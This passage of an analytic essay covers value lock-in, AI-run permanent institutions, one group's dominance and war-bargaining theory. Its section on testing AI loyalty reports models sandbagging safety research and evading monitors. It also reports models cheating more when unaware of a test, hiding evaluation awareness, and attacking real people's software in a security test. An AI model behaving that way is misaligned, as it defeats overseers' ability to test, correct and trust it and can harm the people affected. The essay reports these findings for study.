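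The same techniques could also block changes that the founders would have welcomed after more thought. If the minds have moral status, repeatedly resetting and testing them might be a moral catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this but note that an unscrupulous government could do it anyway.

### Why voting cannot fix a shared mistake

Voting works very well against random mistakes. Suppose eleven copies judge a case and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of error. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 462 × 0.01<sup>6</sup> × 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or four in ten billion. If the copies gave one ruling a year for a million years, the chance of at least one wrong ruling would be about one in 2,300.

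Now suppose that one situation in every thousand misleads all the copies in the same way, perhaps because it involves a clever but faulty argument. All eleven then vote for the wrong answer. Over a million years they would give about 1,000 wrong rulings, and extra copies would not help:

| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority if all errors are independent | Chance if 0.1% of situations also mislead every copy |
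|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.1% |

Copies of one mind are especially likely to share mistakes, and an existing AI model shows the kind of flaw they might share. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a coding test in which OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched tasks under different descriptions. The model met about 16 per cent of the hidden criteria when the task was described as work on AI capabilities, but only about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. An OpenAI employee said there was no evidence that the model did this strategically. In most of the real work sessions where researchers had noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag it. If eleven copies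 of this model audited one another, they would probably all have the same weakness.

A panel of differently designed minds would share fewer mistakes. But they might also start with slightly different values, so the institution would be less sure that each one represented what the founders wanted.

One wrong ruling would not necessarily change a society's values permanently, since the next panel starts again from the original mind. A mistake is much more dangerous if it leads someone to alter the stored original or the rules for consulting it, because every later check would then use the altered version. An institution could protect itself by making the original and the rules almost impossible to change, but it would then be unable to correct any flaw they had from the beginning.

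### Immortality, designed citizens and self-modification

MacAskill describes other ways for values to last that rely less on formal institutions. For example, rulers could become immortal by uploading their minds or through medicine that stops ageing. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s making copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Sandberg's estimate suggests that a longer life alone would not have kept Stalin in power for very long. Filling the security services with copies would protect him more, because it would replace the people who usually carry out coups. But this would work only if every copy were content to serve, and copies as ambitious as Stalin might not be.

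Rulers could also design the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for biological children. He thinks the citizens of a permanent dictatorship would be much more likely to sincerely approve of the regime, because someone had designed them to, than to secretly hate it, as people often imagine. A ruler who was certain that nobody would ever rebel would not need surveillance.

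The same power could also stop values from changing in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it might end once parents could ensure that their children agreed with them, even if no government forced them to.

Finally, people may learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could make her support permanent to prove her commitment. Ordinary people might come under pressure to adopt an unshakeable hatred of whatever their neighbours condemned. Some of these changes would also remove any wish to undo them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire.

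None of these methods has to be perfect at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would need 17 periods to last a million years. If it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all would be about 42 per cent. If the risk of failure started at 5 per cent and halved with each period, its chance would be about 90 per cent. The process therefore depends on the government becoming more reliable at least as quickly as the periods grow longer.

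### Surviving natural disasters

Over such long periods, even rare disasters become likely. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the risk stayed the same, humanity's chance of avoiding one for a million years would be about 37 per cent. A society that lasts for many millions of years would have to be much harder to destroy than ours.

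A digital society might survive natural disasters that would endanger humans. Diseases would not infect its members. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them, but digital minds could keep running on nuclear power or several years' worth of stored energy. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit Earth in the past 100 million years, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere. A much larger object could melt the planet's surface, but such objects are far rarer, and a technologically advanced society could probably deflect them.

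Biological viruses evolve because copying their genes introduces random errors. In a digital society, error correction would almost eliminate such errors, so computer viruses would rarely evolve this way. People could still write viruses deliberately, and preventing that would be a job for the police.

Changes in the Sun will probably kill all plants and animals on Earth within one to two billion years, and the Sun should swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. To survive, a society would have to settle at least a few other star systems. If these were only a few light years apart, the settlements could still consult one another about difficult cases.

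Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less certain about building minds with the right goals and keeping those goals fixed, although they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift, which is partly why their cautious estimate for a society that lasts trillions of years is only "at least 20%".

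### Hanson's reply: immortal things still change

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 blog post, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within a lifetime. Software can last forever, but programmers keep altering it, and it "consistently rots". He also thinks that a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would still have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

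Hanson is right that immortality is not enough, but *AGI and Lock-in* does not rely on it alone. Firms and cities change partly because new people replace the old ones, and no firm can bring back its founders exactly as they were on its first day. His software example is a closer comparison, but it can support either side. Most software changes because someone edits it or because the systems around it change. An untouched copy of an old program still contains the same instructions, although it may no longer work with anything else. Similarly, a guardian mind might keep its values intact while its understanding of the world became badly out of date.

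Hanson's more serious objection, which he also made against Shulman, is that values may not be separable from the rest of a mind. Finnveden and colleagues accept that he may be right, and they intend their system of resets and supervision to work even if he is. The remaining dispute is whether an old mind can learn enough about a new world to judge it without changing. No firm, city or program has faced this test, so there is little historical evidence either way.

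### Can anyone test a mind's loyalty?

The scheme assumes that people can build AI with the aims they intend and check that they have succeeded. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's developers, because it would need only human-level AI and, with no competitor rushing it, could use slow and expensive methods. It could also tolerate small inaccuracies. For example, an AI that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction would not have to treat every borderline case exactly as its makers would.

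The main test would be to simulate important situations and watch what the AI did. Testers at least as capable as the AI should notice any clue that a situation was simulated, and could remove it. But they could not simulate every situation. A disloyal AI might behave well until someone showed it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The AI could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who could not find them could not simulate this situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever an AI receives this kind of input, along with tools for reading its internal computations.

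In 2026, AI systems often recognised tests, and this sometimes changed what they did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs with the sentence and 34 per cent without it. For its predecessor, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

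Such awareness is often hidden. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The model before it identified tests 72 per cent of the time and mentioned this in 11 per cent of interactions.

Directly reading the computations reveals more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used such tools to examine its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. This gives some support to Finnveden and colleagues' hopes for such tools, since the tools detected awareness that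 the model might not have mentioned. But cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

An AI that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A false description of the test's purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

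Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test of whether models respected warnings. A model succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed this aim, but only 22.8 per cent when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. Examiners therefore can't simply assume that a system is somewhat less loyal than its test results suggest.

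Consulting fresh copies as judges may not reveal how a guardian would act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during a security test. In the simulations, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A guardian might likewise give the right verdict when questioned and then act against it, so an institution would have to test what its minds did as well as what they said.

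Reliable testing may still be possible despite these results. Today's testers face a new and more capable model every few months, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A society that stopped improving its AI could spend centuries refining its tests for the same model.

However, the founders would have to choose the original mind early, when testing methods were least developed, and every later reset would preserve any flaw they had missed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is pessimistic about current methods. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a summary of his lectures, says that none of the available fixes can be counted on yet, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Finnveden and colleagues think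 that if nobody solves this problem, the likely result is rule by AIs with unintended goals rather than a return to ordinary human history.

### Would halting philosophy or technology defeat the purpose?

If testing and supervision were not enough, an institution could avoid whatever made its minds drift. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it could use simple AIs to recognise and block an argument that had caused trouble. It could also ban its own minds, or everyone, from studying philosophy they did not need. In the most extreme case they describe, it could stop all technological and social change so that it would never have to apply its values to anything new. Even an incoherent set of values might then last for millions of years, because nobody would examine it.

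Whether keeping values unchanged would be worthwhile depends on what the founders wanted. A regime whose only aim was to have people honour a certain god in a certain way might lose nothing it cared about, but founders who wanted their descendants to do whatever was truly best would have preserved only their own first guess at what that was. A ban on new technology could also be fatal in the long run, because a society that stopped developing technology before it could travel between the stars would die with Earth.

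A society trying to preserve its values would find it hard to ban philosophy and continue with engineering, even if Finnveden and colleagues are right to doubt that technology alone would cause much drift. If engineers learned to merge two citizens into one mind, someone would have to decide whether the new citizen owned both their houses and owed both their debts. A society that refused to think about such questions would have to guess the answers or ban the invention.

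Blocking dangerous arguments has a similar difficulty. A filter clever enough to understand a subtle argument may be persuaded by it, and a simpler one may miss it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having a supervisor watch certain parts of another mind for signs that its goals are changing, without ever seeing the argument responsible. This partial solution would require much better tools for reading minds than exist now.

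A less drastic option is to make a society resist all changes except those that come about in ways its founders approve of, such as voting or moral reflection. A constitution might let citizens change any law except the one that guarantees elections. This would avoid fixing today's opinions forever, but it would achieve little if citizens could design their children to agree with them, because the same side would always win.

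A society that stops improving its AI can safely rely on the same trusted minds for a million years only if nobody else is building better ones.

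## Could one group become dominant and stay so for good?

A group that ruled the whole world would have no competitors. Nobody has managed this, and according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no totalitarian state has come close. Whether a digital state could do better depends partly on why earlier regimes fell.

### Why past regimes fell

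Finnveden and colleagues name foreign intervention, succession, new technology and rebellion as the four main reasons why states fall or change. Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Foreigners can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

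In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that the most controlling regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer than they did. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people.

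Their successors brought change. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan believes the Politburo could have prevented the collapse by considering only hardliners for Gorbachev's job.

Caplan also explains that hardliners became scarce because senior officials could see that people in free countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact with foreigners, but it would then miss their inventions and fall behind. He concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if it covered the whole world, or if every country were equally poor and oppressive, as in Orwell's *1984*. He admits that the evidence is thin, because the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so connected that they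 count as roughly one case.

Caplan and Anders Sandberg disagree about how much a longer life would extend a dictator's rule. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged. Sandberg, a later guest, estimated only four extra years, based on records of how political leaders' risk of losing power changes with age. The average authoritarian leader already rules for roughly 12 years. Few dictators rule until they die of natural causes, because ambitious people around them overthrow most of them first.

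The average dictator is a poor guide to Stalin, who had already killed many of his potential rivals, but Caplan's figure still requires extraordinary security. If an ageless ruler faced the same risk every year and lasted 16 years on average, the chance of ruling for another 65 years would be under 2 per cent. For the chance to reach Caplan's 80 per cent, the annual risk would have to be only about one in 300. Even then, the ruler would have an even chance of falling within about 200 years.

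Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine could explain this, but so could better methods of holding on to power.

### Which causes would a digital state remove?

A state run by reliable AI would have no succession problem, because its rulers and guardians need not die. It would also be much harder to overthrow from within, because a coup needs soldiers or police who join it or stand aside, and loyal AIs would do neither. A popular uprising would fail if those AIs were strong enough. This assumes that the founders chose AIs that were in fact reliable and loyal.

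Digital minds alone would not protect a state from invasion or new inventions, so it would probably also need to be dominant. Finnveden and colleagues argue that inventions changed societies' values in the past because rival groups started out roughly equal, so a small advantage could decide which of them grew fastest or won a war. If one coalition already had most of the world's wealth and weapons, and as many loyal AIs as it wanted, an invention would be unlikely to help a weak faction enough to reverse the balance. A better kind of AI might be an exception if the rulers had refused to adopt it.

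The foreign influence that Caplan describes might also stop working. AI officials designed to keep their values could visit a free country and return with those values unchanged. A digital tyranny could then trade with free countries and copy their inventions without demoralising its own staff, though its neighbours could still threaten it militarily.

### How a lead in AI could compound

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that once AI can improve itself, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, suggests AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five years, a country one year behind would lack inventions that would once have taken 20 years to develop.

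One country might also become dominant without a war, by outgrowing the others. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could change this. A country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), where *Y*(*t*) is a country's output at time *t*, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth.

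Suppose that one country begins with 60 per cent of world output, and that it neither trades with the others nor lets them copy its technology. The rest of the world trades freely and grows as a single economy. The formula gives these results:

| Growth of the leader's output | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| None yet | 60% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 98% |

The formula eventually implies infinite output, so it must fail at some point, but the leader only needs it to hold until its economy has grown about a hundredfold. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

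A country with less than half of world output could not win this way, because the others could trade with each other and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half. Cutting off trade would be painful, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. But if the economy were doubling every year or faster, the leader might recover quickly. It could also separate from its rivals gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

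Davidson worries most about the objection that technology spreads. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting inventions from elsewhere, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. AI companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies would probably earn a lot by having their AIs tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. Engineers there could then take the robots apart to learn how they work.

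To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson thinks it might block them if a small group had seized power with the help of obedient AIs, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. American restrictions on exports of AI chips are already a step in that direction. He is unsure whether such efforts would succeed.

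A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AIs did all the research, because no human would know anything worth stealing. He also thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. He may be right about research methods, but this would not protect the secrets in robots and other machines that the leading country has sold abroad.

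Allies would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of its members could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

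A company would have a harder time becoming dominant than a country. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined, which has about $400 trillion worth. A company that acquired $1 trillion would have to double it nine times, to $512 trillion, before it lost its monopoly. If the monopoly lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimates that just after AGI it would double closer to once a year, so he considers a company becoming dominant this way unlikely, though still surprisingly plausible. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

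### Hanson's doubt about a runaway leader

Hanson doubts that any group would get so far ahead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that the only takeover scenario MacAskill's 2022 book offers is "foom", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has long been sceptical of this. He can easily imagine many immortal minds competing indefinitely, and notes that bacteria compete fiercely even though people until recently thought they were immortal. Caplan has a similar doubt about technological breakthroughs in general. He thinks modern communications would prevent a country from keeping one to itself long enough to subdue the rest of the world.

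Davidson's argument partly answers Hanson because it does not depend on a single machine making a sudden leap. A large economy could pull ahead gradually, but it would still have to stop its inventions from spreading, which is close to what Caplan considers implausible. Davidson is unsure about this point, so his essay is a weaker reply to Hanson than its growth formula suggests.

### Taking the Sun's energy

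A group could also become dominant by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would soon have far more energy than everyone on the planet. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output would be more than a million times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Davidson points out that expanding into space would not necessarily make a leader more dominant. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if its rivals saw what was at stake. But expansion could make a temporary lead permanent. Without space, a country that had reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would catch up. If it had taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, the others would have too little left to catch up.

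A country might also get more than its share by starting early. Machines could mine asteroids, build solar collectors and use the power to build more machines. If their number doubles every year, a country that starts five years before its rival will have 32 times as many, and will keep that ratio until material or sunlight runs out. The rival could close the gap by starting with 32 times as many machines, but it might not be able to launch that many. Collectors closer to the Sun could also shade those farther out.

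The law would not clearly prevent this. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but American law allows companies to own what they mine from asteroids. The engineering is a greater obstacle. Nobody has built a machine that can mine an asteroid and copy itself, and a programme large enough to develop one would be hard to hide. Rivals who noticed it might attack before it succeeded.

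### What would a dominant power have to control?

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power could leave most of life alone. It would have to stop anyone else from building a comparable army or weapons that could cause worldwide destruction. If it kept copies of everything important in many places, a smaller attack would not bring it down. A rival army would be easy to notice, since it would have to be enormous. They are less sure about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in one with many separate systems.

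The power would also have to stop people from escaping. Colonists beyond its reach could build their own civilisation and return as a threat. This danger would largely disappear once the power controlled everywhere they could go, including other stars.

A dominant group might not need to censor most ideas, because people who hated it could not harm it. It might still need to suppress arguments that could change the loyalties of its AIs and inventions that could threaten it. For example, if its trusted minds were not the best anyone could build, it would have to prevent research into better ones.

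The work of governing is unlikely to stop one group from dominating. China's government already administers nearly a fifth of the world's population, and Finnveden and colleagues see no fundamental reason why a government could not govern everyone.

### The price of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, Amazon rented out eight of Nvidia's A100 chips for about $10 an hour. Together, the chips could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. There were also only enough chips to watch a few million people.

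Historically, the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If it kept to that trend after 2022, the same amount of computing would cost between $1 and $5 an hour in 2026:

| Year | Cost per hour of one watcher | Yearly cost for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, actual price | $10 | $700 trillion |
| 2026, from the trend | $1 to $5 | $70 trillion to $340 trillion |
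| 2042, from the trend | $0.0001 to $0.28 | $8 billion to $19 trillion |

Even the lowest figure for 2026 is more than half of what the world produces in a year. By 2042, the cost might be trivial or still a large part of today's world output, depending on how quickly prices fall. Today's chips are approaching physical limits, which could slow that fall, but AGI could make society much richer and speed up the search for better hardware.

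A government could also save money by using simple software to select what the AI watchers examine. If they examined only 1 per cent of what people did, the 2026 bill would fall to between $0.7 trillion and $3.4 trillion, plus the cost of the software.

Watching other AIs could cost more than watching humans. If each disloyal or untested AI needed a watcher as capable as itself, surveillance would double the cost of running that AI, however cheap computing became. An AI much more capable than its watcher might also do things the watcher did not understand. A dominant power might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

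Caplan doubts that better surveillance would have made past totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the public in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat came from officials who secretly doubted the system. On this view, a digital state's survival would depend more on how well it tests the loyalty of its guardians than on how much it spends watching citizens.

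### How temporary rule could become permanent

A new government would not need all these protections at once. It could reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" by starting with ten secure years and making each later period twice as long as the one before. Whether this could continue for ever depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls.

Suppose the risk of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, or about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero, so the government will eventually fall. In general, permanent rule is possible only if the risks in all the periods add up to a finite number.

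| Risk of losing power in successive periods | Chance of lasting 17 periods (1.3 million years) | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%... | 17% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... | 70% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk falls too slowly for the government to rule forever, but it is still likely to last more than a million years, so the difference would hardly matter to anyone living under it.

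Keeping the risks this low is harder than it looks because each period is twice as long as the one before. Even a constant risk of 10 per cent per period requires the annual risk to halve each time. To halve the risk per period, the government must cut its annual risk to a quarter of its previous level each time. By the seventeenth period, which lasts 655,360 years, the chance of losing power in any one year would have to be about one in 430 billion. The government would have to be almost perfectly safe from enemies, natural disasters, technical faults and its own mistakes.

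Rulers would have strong reasons to start making their rule stable even if they did not want to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could compress many years of inventions, power struggles and wars into a single year. Human leaders might therefore need an unusually stable order just to live out their natural lifespans, and once they had built it, extending it might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that longer lives would give selfish rulers a reason to care about the distant future, since they would expect to live to see it.

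The process may also have begun already. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution could be an example. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in recognisable form. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI institutions on those values, the values might last far longer.

### Would a singleton be worth having?

A singleton could end war and prevent anyone from using weapons that could destroy civilisation. It could also stop rivals from giving up everything else they valued to keep up with one another. Permanence could be useful if it protected basic rights and left citizens free to change other laws by voting.

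Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan expects that any world government would begin democratically, but worries that it could later become totalitarian, leaving no free country to set an example. He also values competition between governments because it pressures them to treat people well and shows which policies work.

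Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He thought the chance would be only 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, but 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted that these numbers involved a lot of guesswork, but he thought the risk depended heavily on whether countries stayed separate.

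MacAskill is especially concerned about rule by one person. People who seek that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and some might torture their enemies for entertainment. Even a kind dictator would probably leave less room for compromise between different moral views. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

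Attempts to prevent one group from becoming permanently dominant could themselves bring this about. In his 2022 book, MacAskill proposed that humanity might spend centuries debating its values before making irreversible choices, and that international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous. He recognised a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to make some institutions permanent to keep worse values from becoming permanent. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce such rules could take over and make its own values permanent, and that MacAskill did not consider this danger. Hanson also expects values to converge much faster under a central authority than through competition. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government.

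Limiting the authority's mandate would only partly answer Hanson. An agency that only enforced a ban on certain weapons would have less to do than a full world government, but it would still need enough force to defeat any country that broke the ban. Nobody could then make the agency stay within its mandate, so its founders would have to rely on having built AIs that would refuse to exceed it.

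## Would the prospect of permanent rule make rivals fight?

If rivals expected a group to gain permanent dominance soon, they would have a strong reason to attack while they still could. But war would be terrible for both sides, and both would be better off with a deal that avoided it. Whether they fought would therefore depend on whether they could make such a deal and trust it.

### Why rational rivals sometimes fight

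In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon treats war as a failed bargain. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so the two sides have less to divide afterwards. If they agreed on how a war would probably end, both would gain by accepting that result without fighting. Fearon argues that greed, fear and the lack of a world government do not explain war on their own, because none of them explains why the two sides fail to reach this deal.

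One explanation for war that Fearon accepts is secret information. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even. Japan knew more about the quality of its own army than Russia did, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely. Russia therefore refused to compromise. Rivals in AI might misjudge each other even more easily. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory, points out that satellite pictures can reveal a rival's weapons and data centres but not which algorithms the data centres are running.

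Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, which arises when one side has no way to hold a rival to a deal. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that students of war have paid this too little attention. For example, secret information cannot easily explain why Britain went to war in 1939, because Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

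In Powell's account, the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power. A weak but rising side has to offer a strong but declining side enough concessions to keep it from attacking. If it cannot offer enough at once, it has to promise more after the shift. The declining side knows that its rival will then be strong enough to break the promise, so it attacks first.

This can happen even if both sides understand each other perfectly and neither enjoys conquest. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fear the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had kept Kuwait and gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would have had great power over the price of oil.

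### A worked example

Suppose one group is about to build AI that would make it much stronger than its only serious rival. Let everything the two could ever have be worth 1. The rival has a 0.5 chance of winning everything if it attacks now, but a 0.1 chance if it waits. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2.

For the declining side, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Fighting later is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is worse than surrender, so after the shift it would have to accept any terms, even if they left it with nothing. The rising side can promise to be generous, but nobody could enforce that promise. It can reliably hand over only what exists before the shift. If the present makes up 5 per cent of the total, it can offer at most 0.05, which is less than 0.3, so the declining side attacks. It can keep the peace if the present makes up half of the total, because it can then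 offer up to 0.5.

More generally, let *a* be the declining side's chance of winning now, *b* its chance later, *c* the cost of war and *s* the present's share of the total. When the rising side dictates the later terms, peace requires

*s* + (1 − *s*) × max(0, *b* − *c*) ≥ *a* − *c*.

The left side is the most the declining group can count on if it waits, and the right side is what it gets by fighting now.

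War is a poor result for the rising side too, since it also has an even chance of winning and would lose as much by fighting. Each side would prefer any share above 0.3 to a war, so if someone could enforce the agreement, any split that gave each side between 0.3 and 0.7 would be better for both than war.

Permanent rule makes war more likely in this example because it shrinks *s*. Suppose the shift is ten years away. For a ruler who cares only about the next 20 years, half of what matters comes before the shift. If victory could bring a million years of rule, and the ruler cared about all of them equally, those ten years would be only a hundred-thousandth of the total. Even a generous payment now might only delay the war, since the declining side could accept it and then attack just before the shift.

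The result also depends on who sets the terms after the shift. In Fearon's model, the rising side does. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers, and it only has to offer its rival what the rival could win by fighting. With the same numbers, this is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 of the future, so the declining side can keep the other 0.3.

| Present's share of the total | Most the declining side can expect if its rival sets the later terms | Most it can expect if it makes the later offers |
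|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 (war) | 0.335 (peace) |
| 25% | 0.25 (war) | 0.475 (peace) |
| 50% | 0.50 (peace) | 0.65 (peace) |

In the top row, peace only just holds under Powell's assumption, and it would fail if the rising side became strong enough to win with small losses. If its losses in a later war were only 0.1, the rising side could take 0.8 of the future by force. The declining side could then expect no more than 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and would attack now. A dominant power could probably both dictate terms and win with small losses, so the pessimistic column is the better guide to permanent rule.

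### How doubt and delay could keep the peace

Unlike the declining side in the example, real governments would not know exactly what is coming, and this might make them more patient. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a rival may doubt that AI can give any country the power to do so, that the United States is about to gain that power, or that Americans would use it to crush their rivals.

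Suppose the declining side now has half of everything and will keep it unless all three of these things turn out to be true. Since it could get 0.3 by fighting, it would do better to wait as long as it thought the chance of all three being true was below about 40 per cent. If it gave each one an even chance, the combined risk would be 12.5 per cent, and waiting would be worth about 0.44. If it thought each was 80 per cent likely, the risk would be 51 per cent, and waiting would be worth only about 0.24.

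Reassurance therefore does not have to be perfect, but Patell and Guest also explain why promises made today may not count for much. The prize could be so large that an aggressive government would pretend to be peaceful until it had won. A penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Even a sincere government could be replaced by a harsher one, or change its mind as dominance came within reach. The LessWrong post adds that other countries normally punish a treaty-breaker by cutting trade and military ties, which would not work against a country that no longer needed them.

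A slower shift would also help keep the peace. In Powell's version, a shift causes war only if a single step in it is bigger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting, which here is 0.4. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step equals that loss, which is why peace was so fragile, but ten steps of 0.04 would each be too small to cause war.

Rivals might tolerate many of each other's small gains and then fight over one that mattered much more, as states have done over a mountain pass or a strategic river. With AI, the decisive gain might come when a system begins to improve itself rapidly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival had obviously reached this point.

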